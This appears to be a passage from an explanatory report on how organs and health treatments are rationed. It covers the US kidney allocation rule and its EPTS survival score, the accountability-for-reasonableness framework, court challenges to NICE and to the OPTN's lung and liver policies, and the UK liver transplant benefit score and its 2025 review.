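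This rule was easy to understand and would still have prevented the worst mismatches. But the committee had already studied and rejected a purer version of age matching, which ranked candidates by how close their birth dates were to the donor's. In 2008 it concluded that age alone was not an objective medical criterion, because it ignores conditions such as diabetes. It also concluded that older candidates would lose out, because donors tend to be younger than the people waiting. The committee returned to age matching mainly because people had asked for something simpler.

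Like the last forecast, the new one showed transplants shifting from older patients to younger ones. American Medical News' *Kidney transplant plan would give preference to younger patients* (2011) reported that the share going to people aged 18 to 34 would rise from 11% to 18%, while the share going to those aged 65 and over would fall from 16% to 11%. An editorial, MDedge's *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal*, called the draft much better than LYFT but complained that it still caused this shift. The Hospitalist reported a false rumour that nobody over 60 would get a kidney.

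A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that usually destroys the kidneys slowly, objected that they had kept their kidneys working longer by living healthily, and would now get lower priority because they needed a transplant at an older age.

The decisive objection to age matching was legal. The Age Discrimination Act restricts the use of age in federally funded programmes, and in August 2011 the committee heard that age matching violated the Act by using age as an arbitrary dividing line. Friedewald told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected. The committee dropped age matching after consulting lawyers, although many experts considered it fairer than a system that ignored age. Feedback collected in the OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update* showed general support for the other half of the draft, which matched the best kidneys to the patients expected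 to live longest.

The law allows some uses of age in organ allocation, and children below a strict age limit have priority for some kidneys. *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* (Engen and Barletta, 2026) defends that limit as transparent and practical, but notes that a gradual scale could also help young adults whose kidney disease began in childhood.

### The compromise

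The committee kept the part of the draft that people had supported and published a full proposal in September 2012. As before, the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest would go first to a few groups with special claims, such as nearby children and past living donors, then to the fifth of adults likely to live longest, and then to everyone else if nobody ahead of them accepted. Everyone else would compete for the remaining kidneys mainly by waiting time, at one point a year.

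Friedewald's comparison shows what the committee gave up as it went from one idea to another:

| Draft | Life years gained | Transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching alone (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

By this measure, the final rule gave up two thirds of the gain from LYFT so that far more older people would get transplants. The legal objection to age matching alone meant about 6,800 fewer life years. UNOS (2012) showed the same figures in a webinar during the public comment period, so people could see how many life years the compromise would give up before they responded to it.

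The life-year figures make that loss look larger than it was. The 8,380 comes from multiplying the number of transplants by recipients' median survival, which was 11.82 years under the old rule and 12.73 under the new one. That total includes years recipients would have lived on dialysis without a transplant. The OPTN also reports the years recipients gain compared with staying on the waiting list, which rise only from 5.01 to 5.27. Using those figures instead gives a gain of about 2,100 life years, so most of the 8,380 reflects choosing recipients who would live longer in any case.

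The compromise also did much more for highly sensitised patients. Under the old rule, unsensitised candidates received about 17 compatible offers a year. Those whose antibodies reacted to almost every donor received 0.09, or about one every 11 years, even with four bonus points. The committee replaced the flat bonus with a sliding scale based on how rarely sensitised patients got offers. The scale runs from 0.08 points at a sensitisation of 20% to 202.1 points at 100%, equal to 202 years of waiting. But points can't help a patient with no compatible donor nearby, so the most sensitised patients also got priority for kidneys from across the country.

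The committee changed several details after public comment. It had planned to make every patient consent to a particular range of kidney quality, but after people objected, it limited the requirement to the lowest-quality kidneys. Eight comments and two of the OPTN's regions opposed the credit for years spent on dialysis before joining the list, but the committee kept it unchanged. It rejected a proposed cap on the credit after finding in its data that a cap would disproportionately harm minority candidates. The board approved the policy in June 2013.

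### A survival estimate people could follow

To choose the longest-lived fifth of candidates, the rule uses an estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS) score with only four inputs: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. For someone without diabetes, the formula is:

EPTS = 0.047 × (years of age over 25) + 0.398 if there was a previous transplant + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 if not yet on dialysis

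Diabetes adds 1.262 to the result and changes how the other inputs count. For patients with diabetes, age and years on dialysis count for about a third less, a previous transplant counts for about 60% less, and not yet being on dialysis lowers the result by 0.218 instead of raising it by 0.130. The OPTN then converts the result into a percentile, where a lower figure means a longer expected life. Patients at 20% or below get first priority for the best kidneys.

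| Patient | Formula result | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, not on dialysis | 0.13 | 1% |
| Aged 40, five years on dialysis | 1.27 | 17% |
| Aged 50, not on dialysis | 1.31 | 18% |
| Aged 64, not on dialysis | 1.96 | 36% |
| Aged 27, diabetes, two failed transplants, eight years on dialysis | 1.96 | 36% |

People had complained that LYFT had too many variables, and the committee could show that a shorter list was nearly as accurate. The four-input formula, EPTS, has a c-statistic of 0.693. Adding every available measurement raised it only to about 0.71, because much of what determines survival is missing from the data. MELD, the liver score, reaches 0.867, but EPTS can be less accurate because it only divides candidates into two groups, while MELD has to rank them all.

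The two formulas also differ in what they measure. LYFT measured how much a patient would gain from a transplant, whereas EPTS measures how long the patient would live afterwards, which Das treats as a separate goal. The committee had rejected a system based on survival after transplant in 2008 because of this difference. It pointed out that people with type 1 diabetes often do well with a transplant but badly on dialysis. They therefore have a lot to gain and little time to wait, but EPTS counts their diabetes against them.

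The last two rows of the table come from *Fixing a Mismatch*, a 2025 paper that argues for matching by age again. It objects that the 64-year-old could outrank the 27-year-old after a longer wait, although the younger patient has more years of life to lose. The 20% cutoff causes a similar problem, because patients at 20% and 21% are medically almost the same but only one of them gets first claim. In an April 2011 letter to the OPTN, the American Society of Nephrology warned that survival models separate very different patients well but cannot precisely rank similar ones.

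UNOS's data scientists later worried about false precision in allocation scores. Robinson told Princeton Alumni Weekly that they called him to ask how many decimal places a score should have. If two patients differ only at the fourteenth decimal place, the score is no better than a coin toss for choosing between them, and the data scientists thought the system should make that clear.

The formula also brought back much of the age preference that had caused the legal trouble. Friedewald's slides give the share of each age group on the waiting list that fell in the top fifth:

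| Age | Share in the top fifth |
|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | 96.7% |
| 26 to 35 | 80.6% |
| 36 to 45 | 43.8% |
| 46 to 55 | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 0% |

People aged 56 and over made up 46% of the adults on the list, and none of them qualified. The committee could answer that age was now one of four medical predictors, that a 50-year-old in good health could still qualify, and that the priority covered only a fifth of kidneys. These points may satisfy US law, but they make little difference to a healthy 60-year-old. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*, a paper on European human rights law, argues that a longevity criterion could amount to direct discrimination if it systematically excluded the elderly. The committee received 16 comments on EPTS, some about its accuracy and some about age, and adopted the score unchanged.

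### Forecasts and results

Before the final rule took effect, registry researchers Israni, Salkowski and colleagues published their forecast for it in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States*. They predicted that transplants would fall by 4.1% for candidates aged 50 to 64 and by 2.7% for those aged 65 and over, rise for sensitised patients, and change little by race. They expected almost no change in deaths on the waiting list, which would go from 4,842 to 4,860 a year if their figures for each age group are added up.

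After the launch, highly sensitised patients did receive many more transplants. Black candidates' share also rose, though Israni and colleagues had predicted little or no increase. The OPTN had hoped for this rise, and counting dialysis time from the beginning was one of the changes meant to produce it.

Survival is harder to judge because the new rule deliberately gave more kidneys to patients who are highly sensitised or have spent years on dialysis, and both groups face higher risks after a transplant. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, a 2019 study, found that middle-aged recipients may have borne a disproportionate share of the additional deaths that followed the change. The simulation had predicted longer median survival for recipients as a whole. The OPTN had warned in its proposal that comparisons of the years before and after a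 new policy need caution, because donors and medical practice change too. It also listed eight questions it would use to judge the policy, including whether any group of patients had suffered unintended effects.

The new rule's clearest disappointment was its failure to reduce kidney waste, which the committee had expected it to do partly by offering the lowest-quality kidneys over a wider area. While the committee was still working on the proposal, KFF Health News reported that more than 2,600 kidneys went unused each year. With about 11,000 transplants, that was a little under a fifth of the combined total. Hart and colleagues put the share at 29.3% in 2024. The two figures come from different sources, and the rule may not have caused the rise.

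Simulation was poorly suited to predicting this because the program assumed, as with the later lung forecasts, that transplant teams would keep accepting and refusing organs as they had before. Israni and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added that a one-year simulation could not show what would happen in later years. For instance, a sudden improvement in sensitised patients' chances should partly fade once those who have waited longest have had their transplants.

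The years of debate also left a large geographic inequality mostly unaddressed. According to Stanford HAI, waiting times could differ as much as twentyfold between the local areas in which the OPTN first offered organs. Robinson observes that arguments about fairness between patients drew attention away from these boundaries. The OPTN had acknowledged in 2008 that its approach would not solve the problem. After a patient's lawsuit over lungs in 2017, it began to replace such boundaries, and in 2021 it switched kidney policy to a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes an early study at one large centre, which had more offers and more transplants after the switch. There were also concerns about lower-quality organs and longer cold storage.

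### Patients who never reach the list

About 341,000 Americans had kidney failure in 2005, according to the OPTN's 2008 document, but only 76,502 people were registered for a kidney transplant in August 2008. Many of the others could not have benefited from a transplant. Some could have, but no doctor had referred them or no transplant centre had accepted them. The simulations included only people on the waiting list, so forecasts by age or race could not show how a draft rule would affect people who were not on the list.

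Robinson considers this one of the system's main faults. Regulators grade transplant centres on how well their patients do and can shut down a centre with poor results. At a professional meeting, he heard a surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." The grading gives centres a reason to turn away patients who might miss check-ups because they live far from the hospital, or who have nobody at home to help them recover.

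The committee discussed late referral and chose credit for time on dialysis as the remedy. A patient who joins the list after five years on dialysis now starts with five points instead of none. The credit makes up for a delay in joining the list, but it doesn't help patients whom no centre will list.

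## Giving reasons and hearing challenges

The OPTN's kidney committee listened to objections for years, then adopted a rule that denied almost everyone over 55 first priority for the best kidneys. People who lose under such a rule may ask why they should accept it and what they can do if they think it is wrong. The answer that rationing bodies cite most often comes from Norman Daniels, the philosopher who objected to the limits on NICE's Citizens Council, and the psychiatrist James Sabin.

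### Accountability for reasonableness

Daniels had argued that justice requires universal access to health care because illness narrows the range of lives a person can choose. But this principle is too general to settle the questions rationing bodies face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* gives two examples. People may agree that the sickest deserve some priority, but disagree about how much when others would benefit far more. They may also agree that trivial benefits should never outweigh a large one, as many did about tooth capping in Oregon, but disagree about whether modest benefits to many people should.

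Daniels and Sabin therefore concentrated on how a body reaches its decisions. Their premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work*, is that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. Someone who would have chosen a different weight for severe illness might still accept NICE's if NICE explained it, listened to objections and was willing to change it. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

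- Publicity: the body openly states its decisions and its reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that people who want to find fair terms would accept as relevant to meeting a population's health needs within a budget.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

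The Seattle dialysis committee would have failed the first requirement of Daniels and Sabin's framework, because it did not give outsiders the reasons for its decisions. Daniels and Sabin report that public health systems in Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the UK now explicitly apply the framework. According to *Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2010), NICE has argued that following it makes its guidance legitimate.

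Critics have focused on relevance, the only condition that limits which reasons a body may use. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that it excludes very little. NICE could weigh cost-effectiveness against severity, innovation, the end of life, social disadvantage and the needs of children, and these and many other considerations have some bearing on value for money in health care. When such considerations conflict, committee members have to rely on intuition, which in Badano's view lets custom and vested interests influence the result. Badano also objects that the framework allows cost-effectiveness to dominate, which may require a few people to give up a great deal so that many others each gain a little.

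Daniels had already replied to a similar complaint about relevance in *Just health*, a response to several critics. He says that he never expected everyone to agree on the reasons and that a body may need to vote. He wants deliberation first, so that even those who lose the vote can see that the winning reasons were relevant. This lets a committee end an argument but doesn't help it decide how much each reason should count. For example, the Citizens Council voted that severity mattered, but NICE had to find its severity weights elsewhere.

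Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, asks what kind of fairness the process produces. Any result of an honest game of roulette is fair, because there is no separate standard for who ought to win. Rationing differs in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A body that discriminated by race could not defend the result by pointing to its procedures, and a good enough philosophical argument might one day settle a question without any process. Rid calls this "constrained pure procedural justice" and thinks the four conditions need more detail before they can achieve it. Daniels replied that his book had already made this view clear. The constraints can be decisive in practice, as when federal officials rejected Oregon's list under disability law despite its public meetings.

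The premise is also open to doubt because, as Charlton and colleagues (2024) point out in *The ethical canary*, people disagree about what makes a procedure fair, just as they disagree about principles. Some people want a say as well as an explanation, but none of the four conditions requires the public to take part. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions* describes newer criteria that add "voice", meaning that the public can participate directly and influence the outcome.

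Bodies that endorse the framework do not always follow it. The Dutch Healthcare Institute has adopted it, but the results of Dutch drug price negotiations stay secret. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* notes that outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a decision to fund or refuse a treatment was reasonable.

### Exceptions for individual patients

People can challenge a rationing body in three main ways. A patient can ask for an exception, which leaves the rule as it is. Someone who thinks the body treated them unfairly or misread the evidence can appeal its decision. People can also sue over the rule itself or the way the body made it.

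In the UK, NHSBT sets national criteria for who can join the liver transplant list. Since 2011, a National Appeals Panel has considered patients who do not meet them. The patient's doctors apply, and each of the country's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the request. Approval takes four votes. The patient must have a better than 50% chance of living five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also either face a risk of more than 9% of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant, or have a poor quality of life that a new liver should improve. The panel decides ordinary cases within five working days, and centres have 12 hours to respond to the most urgent ones.

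The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, about 15 a year, and approved 128 of them.

| | Appeals | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, most urgent | 56 | 52 |
| Adults, other | 83 | 66 |
| Children | 10 | 10 |

The panel declined 19 appeals, 12 of which involved cancer. It approved 118 adults, of whom 95 received a liver and 23 did not, most often because they became too ill. Of the adults who had a transplant, 98% survived for one year and 90% for five, compared with about 95% and 83% of patients nationally who had a first, non-emergency transplant.

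These results suggest that the standard criteria exclude some people who would do well. The panel may also be too cautious, since its threshold is a 50% chance of surviving five years and the patients it approves do much better than that. Age probably explains part of the difference, because half of those who received a liver were 39 or younger. The figures also leave out patients whose doctors never appealed. Patients cannot apply directly, so they need a doctor who is willing to argue their case.

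In the UK, a successful appeal puts a patient on the list but gives no extra priority, except in the most urgent cases. In the US, a hospital can ask a review board to grant a liver patient exception points, which affect the patient's ranking. In 2019 a national board replaced the regional boards, which had applied different standards to similar patients.

### Appeals against NICE's decisions

NICE lets the organisations it consults on a treatment, including the manufacturer, patient groups and professional bodies, appeal against its final draft. They can argue that NICE acted unfairly, went beyond its powers or reached a conclusion that was unreasonable given the evidence. An appeal panel can send the draft back to the committee but cannot write its own recommendation. Individual patients have no right of appeal.

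The first appeal concerned Relenza, an inhaled flu drug that NICE rejected in its first decision, in 1999. *A Terrible Beauty* (Timmins, Rawlins and Appleby, 2016), a history co-written by NICE's first chairman, explains that the drug seemed to shorten symptoms from six days to five. Flu is most dangerous for older people, but only 70 of the 6,000 trial patients were elderly. NICE thought the drug might cost nearly £100 million in an epidemic year. The head of its manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, called the decision "ludicrous" and threatened to take the company out of the UK.

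NICE dealt with the appeal in days and kept its recommendation, and ministers supported it. A year later, when evidence began to show that Relenza kept some vulnerable patients out of hospital, NICE recommended limited use during serious outbreaks. The case fits what Daniels and Sabin meant by revision, since NICE had promised to look again if new evidence emerged, and it changed its recommendation because of better data rather than the company's threat. It also shows how much NICE depended on the government, which could have given in to that threat.

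### Eisai and the economic model

In January 2007 the drug company Eisai asked the High Court to review NICE's guidance on three drugs for Alzheimer's disease. NICE had restricted the drugs to more advanced cases, after earlier recommending them for mild ones too. Another manufacturer and a patient group joined the case, which was the first against NICE.

The main dispute was over the spreadsheet containing the economic model on which NICE had based its decision. NICE gave the organisations it consulted only a read-only copy, so they could see the formulas but could not change an assumption to see how it affected the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts a drug's extra cost at £3,000 per patient and its benefit at 0.06 QALYs, or £50,000 per QALY. If the drug kept patients out of care homes a little longer than the model assumed, the extra cost might be only £1,800, or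 £30,000 per QALY. A company with a working copy could test that possibility and find out which assumptions determined the result.

According to Casemine's case summary, *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, NICE argued that checking the model was its own job. It also said that releasing the model would breach the confidence of the academics who built it and delay each appraisal by two or three months. The High Court rejected five of the six claims against NICE, according to BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008). It accepted only the claim that the guidance was not clear enough to protect some patients from discrimination.

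On 1 May 2008 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on the model. The judges gave some weight to the extra time and cost, but thought fairness mattered more in a process that was already long. They also noted that the health department had paid for the model, which weakened the case for keeping it confidential. NICE's general openness counted against it, because the locked spreadsheet was the one exception. According to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* (2008), NICE had to send a working copy to every organisation it had consulted, give them 42 days to respond, and pay the costs of the appeal and 60% of Eisai's earlier costs.

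The case took about 16 months and most clearly benefited the companies and other groups that NICE consults. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE accepted it would have to release working models on request. Patients with mild Alzheimer's gained nothing at first because the court left the guidance in force. NICE did not recommend the drugs for them until 2011, after a new appraisal.

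Later cases clarified what NICE had to disclose. In 2009 Servier, which made an osteoporosis drug, won because NICE had not tried hard enough to get permission to share a model it had promised to keep confidential. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had written the original model in its case and could run its own tests, lost a similar challenge over an arthritis drug the same year.

Syrett examined six cases from Australia, New Zealand, and England and Wales in which someone challenged a decision to limit a treatment on grounds of cost. The challengers won four, each time only because the procedure had been unfair. Judges refused to decide whether an agency had weighed the evidence correctly, which they said was a matter for experts. The Court of Appeal came a little closer to reviewing the substance in a further appeal by Servier, *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical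 Excellence*. It told NICE to decide again because the agency had not properly explained why it rejected some of the company's trial data.

Daniels and Sabin doubt that courts are equipped to judge limits on health care, and want agencies to settle disputes internally. Syrett thinks courts could help enforce the framework, but finds that they enforce only part of it. Courts do not test whether an agency's reasons are relevant, and they require it to explain itself mainly to those it consults. One judge said an agency's reasons need only satisfy a "technically informed reader", whereas Daniels and Sabin wanted agencies to publish their reasons so that the public would learn why limits are necessary.

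A fairer process may also leave the decision unchanged. In New Zealand, patients sued the national drug agency because it had refused, without consulting anyone, to pay for 12 months of Herceptin. In 2008 the court ordered a consultation. The agency received more than 300 responses and refused again. A newly elected government then funded the treatment, as it had promised during the campaign.

### Two lawsuits over lungs

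Drug companies mostly sue to get information or another hearing. Transplant patients may need an organ within weeks, so they ask courts to act much faster.

In 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was waiting for lungs in a Philadelphia hospital. The OPTN offered lungs from adult donors to adults and adolescents in the donor's area before it offered them to children under 12, however ill the children were. Few donors are children, so Sarah had little chance of getting lungs in time. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, declined to intervene. Sarah's parents sued on 5 June, and the same day a federal judge ordered Sebelius to stop applying the age rule to Sarah. He soon issued a similar order for an 11-year-old boy at the same hospital.

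Five days after the first order, the OPTN's executive committee held an emergency meeting. It kept the age rule but let hospitals ask a lung review board to also consider a child under 12 as an adolescent. Sarah received adult lungs on 12 June. They failed, but she survived after a second transplant three days later. The committee had set the exception to expire after a year, but the OPTN made it permanent in 2014.

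The old rule had a medical rationale. So few young children needed lungs that there was no reliable way to score them, and surgeons often have to trim adult lungs to fit a child. But these reasons did not justify passing over a very sick child whose surgeons thought they could use adult lungs, and a review board was a reasonable remedy. The judge's order was harder to defend as a way to allocate organs. It moved two named children up the list, and the patients who would otherwise have received those lungs had no lawyer in court because nobody yet knew who they were.

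The second lawsuit changed the rule for everyone. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old with a severe lung disease, was in a New York hospital. Lungs went first to candidates in the donor's "donation service area", the territory of the organisation that recovered the organs, even when patients just outside it were much sicker. Holman sued the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the court ordered it to begin an emergency review. Within days the OPTN replaced the areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital.

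The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, notes that the public had 61 days to comment, but only after the change. The change helped very sick patients near the border of a donation area, but less urgent patients who had benefited from living in an area with many donors lost their first claim to lungs donated there.

### Regions against one another over livers

The Holman case threatened the rule for livers, which used the same borders. The Markup's *How a Group of Health Executives Transformed the Liver Transplant System* (2023) explains that a liver went first to the sickest matching patient in the donor's service area, then to one of 11 larger regions, and then to the rest of the country. In December 2017, after work that began in 2012, the OPTN's board approved a plan to share livers more widely while keeping some of these borders.

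The plan never took effect. In July 2018, patients in New York, California and Massachusetts, where candidates often had to become sicker before they were offered a liver, sued for a broader change. On 31 July, HHS told the OPTN to stop relying on service areas and regions. That December the board approved "acuity circles", which offer livers to the sickest patients within 150, 250 and then 500 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. The public had 25 days to comment on the new policy. GAO reports that the abandoned plan had two comment periods, of 62 and 64 days.

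The other side then objected under the Final Rule, which lets people send criticisms of a policy to the health secretary. In March 2019 HRSA asked the OPTN to respond to a criticism of the circles. The OPTN replied 12 days later, in OPTN (2019), and in April HHS declined to set the policy aside. Randall Callahan and three other patients waiting for livers then sued in Georgia, along with a group of hospitals that stood to lose livers to patients elsewhere. Justia's *Randall Callahan, et al v. United States Dept. of HHS, et al* (2019) lists hospitals in Georgia, Michigan, Indiana, Iowa, Missouri, Kansas, Kentucky, Virginia and Oregon. The California Hospital Association, by contrast, welcomed the new policy in *CHA Applauds Court Decision to Move Forward With Implementation*.

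The challengers argued that HHS should have referred the policy to an advisory committee and published it for comment in the government's official journal. The judge refused to stop the policy, and it took effect on 14 May 2019. A day after her refusal, she blocked it while they appealed, so the old rule returned. In September the federal appeals court ruled that HHS had not needed to take either step (Atkinson 2019, *HHS Properly Handled New Liver Transplant Rule*). On 16 January 2020 the judge rejected the remaining request for an injunction. The circles came back on 4 February (HRSA, *Liver policy*), after a delay of nearly nine months.

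The judge also held that the OPTN is not an "agency" under the law that lets people challenge federal decisions, according to Midpage's *Callahan v. United States Department*. Challengers therefore have to show that HHS, which supervises the OPTN, acted unlawfully, even though the OPTN writes the rules. This weakens the enforcement that Daniels and Sabin called for, because a court can review HHS more easily than the OPTN.

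The case made public some information that the comment period had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the appeals court later upheld the release of what the court called "embarrassing internal communications" among people at UNOS.

Patients with high scores near large coastal cities had the most to gain from the circles, and those in areas that had kept more of their own livers had the most to lose. UNOS says in *Policy impact* (2023), a response to questions from The Markup, that the policy has saved the lives of more of the sickest patients. That could be true nationally even if fewer people in some states received livers, and the claim doesn't cover people with liver disease who never reach the waiting list.

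### A check on bad rules or a way around deliberation

The best evidence for the lawsuits is that the borders lasted so long without them. The Final Rule had restricted the use of geography since March 2000, but in November 2017 lungs still went first to people inside the donor's service area. The kidney committee debated fairness for eight years and did little about a similar problem. The OPTN could explain how the borders had come about but could not show that they met the federal standard. It abandoned them for lungs within days after someone asked a court to apply that standard.

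Not everyone who loses under a rule can sue. Drug companies brought five of the six cases that Syrett examined, and hospital systems joined the patients in Callahan. Sarah Murnaghan's parents won national attention while other families were also waiting. People who lose a small chance of treatment because of a court order seldom know it and would have trouble proving it if they did.

Whether a lawsuit cuts deliberation short depends largely on what happens after the challenger wins. The order in Eisai improved the discussion because everyone NICE had consulted got the same working model and 42 days to use it. In Holman, the court ordered only a review, and officials chose how to respond. Acting quickly was justified because patients on the wrong side of a border were dying, but the OPTN consulted the public only after the new rule was in force. For more than five years, the circle the OPTN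 had drawn in a few days determined who was offered lungs first.

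## Finding and repairing harm after launch

A patient can't challenge a rule in court unless she knows that it works against her. Miriam Holman could point to a border on a map, but a patient ranked by a statistical formula usually can't tell whether it puts her at a disadvantage. The formula's designers may not find out either until they have years of results, as happened with a liver score in the UK and a kidney test in the US.

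### The transplant benefit score

Since March 2018, NHSBT's National Liver Offering Scheme has covered livers from donors who die after a brain injury, which make up about half of all donor livers. When a donor dies because the heart stops, the liver goes to the closest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient, according to a guide to the scheme by the British Liver Trust, a charity that helped NHSBT consult patients.

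For each of these livers, the scheme ranks most adults by the transplant benefit score (TBS):

TBS = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Both predictions count only the next five years, so a score can't exceed 1,826 days. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next. For most patients, time spent waiting doesn't add to the score. NHSBT chose this score after simulating rankings by need, outcome and benefit and comparing the deaths and life years under each.

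The five-year limit had a practical reason. NHSBT lacked longer-term data when it set up the scheme, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often strikes people in early adulthood.) But the limit also changes what the score measures, as two invented patients show:

| | Aged 25 | Aged 65 |
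|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without one | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Gain within five years | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Remaining years of life, with a transplant | 42 | 14.5 |
| Remaining years of life, without one | 7 | 2.5 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 35 | 12 |

The 65-year-old gets the liver because their score is three times as high, although the 25-year-old would gain almost three times as many years. The score excludes any benefit after the fifth year, which is when a young person gets most of the benefit from a transplant.

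The five-year limit also makes the ranking depend mainly on how soon each patient is predicted to die without a transplant. Most recipients of any age survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant hardly differs between patients. NHSBT set out to rank patients by benefit, but the result comes close to ranking them by need.

### Younger patients and cancer patients

Researchers tested the score using data on 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed over two decades, and published their results in 2024. They compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 and over:

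| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD, from blood tests) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, the UK's usual measure, but the older group's score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the waiting list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Rankings in the US and the Eurotransplant countries, which use versions of MELD, showed no such preference for older patients.

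Age may be a fair predictor, since an older person with the same blood tests could well die sooner. But the researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might have made the predictions less accurate. The only data on survival without a transplant come from people who went without one for a time, and they may differ from those who got a liver quickly.

Evidence over a longer period is less dramatic than the invented example. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with those who did not. The survival gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70. These figures still count survival over a limited period, which understates the gain for the youngest. Even so, they don't support a score that credits older patients with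 twice the benefit.

Patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, had a different problem. Several of the same researchers had written to *The Lancet* in March 2023 about what they called "implausible algorithm output". PSC Support and the other groups understood that NHSBT had adjusted the algorithm after monitoring showed an unintended consequence for these patients. In April 2025 the groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

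### Fewer deaths on the list

NHSBT's case for the scheme is that it improved survival. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who are NHSBT statisticians and members of its liver committees, found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the first two years. Patients also survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not worsen. As more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, death rates on the list became similar across age groups.

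That last result is the best answer to the complaint about age, because if a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old now face about the same risk of dying while they wait, the scheme has arguably corrected an imbalance. But waiting can also harm patients in ways that death rates don't measure. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list, told the charities that by the second year they could do nothing but "nap on the sofa".

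Later results are also less clear than the early ones. NHSBT has published regular monitoring reports, most recently the *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* in October 2025. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one group did slightly worse than any before the launch. The pandemic disrupted part of that period, and NHSBT suspended the usual ranking for more than three months in 2020.

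The same report contains a sign of the shift in age, which total deaths alone would not have revealed. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, but the age mix of people who received livers from brain-death donors changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.00066).

Monitoring did help NHSBT make smaller corrections. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change into the liver software, which altered how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver. NHSBT removed the change eight days later. In October 2022, NHSBT re-estimated the formula from newer data. In the new version, whether a patient was in hospital was a statistically significant factor for patients without cancer. But NHSBT set that factor's effect to zero in May 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee.

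### The 2025 review

Changing the scheme's goal was a much larger job. NHSBT opened a formal review, surveyed patients and their families, and asked whether livers should go by need, outcome or benefit. The seven patient groups published their statement online in April 2025, and 103 people signed it within a week. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but they wanted NHSBT to count quality of life, reconsider the weight on age, look beyond five years, and submit the calculation to peer review and explain it openly.

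The draft recommendations of September 2025 met many of these demands, judging by PSC Support's *NLOS*, its response to the draft. The main ones were:

- to rank patients by need, including quality of life and other clinical facts as well as blood tests
- to stop using age as an unadjusted variable
- to give standard exception points for certain diagnoses
- to let patients appeal against their priority, and to provide a tool for calculating scores

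The right to appeal would fill a gap, because the existing appeals panel has little say over the order of the list. The change of goal is more debatable. NHSBT could have kept benefit as the goal and lengthened the window to 10 or 20 years, though longer predictions would have been less certain. A score based on need avoids that uncertainty, but NHSBT had simulated and rejected such a score before 2018. Quality of life will be hard to include, since the review found no validated way to measure it for this purpose.

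The committee had finished its review by December 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) credited the work to the committee and Doug Thorburn, who co-wrote the paper defending the scheme. Manas named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the next phase, which is to replace the scheme. Rowe, one of its published critics, co-wrote both the *Lancet* letter and the study of age. Mumford heads NHSBT's transplant statistics.

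The replacement has been slow to arrive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), in November 2025 statisticians were still working out the effects of the recommendations. In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant still described the TBS as its method of matching livers, and there was no public sign of a new score by late 2026.

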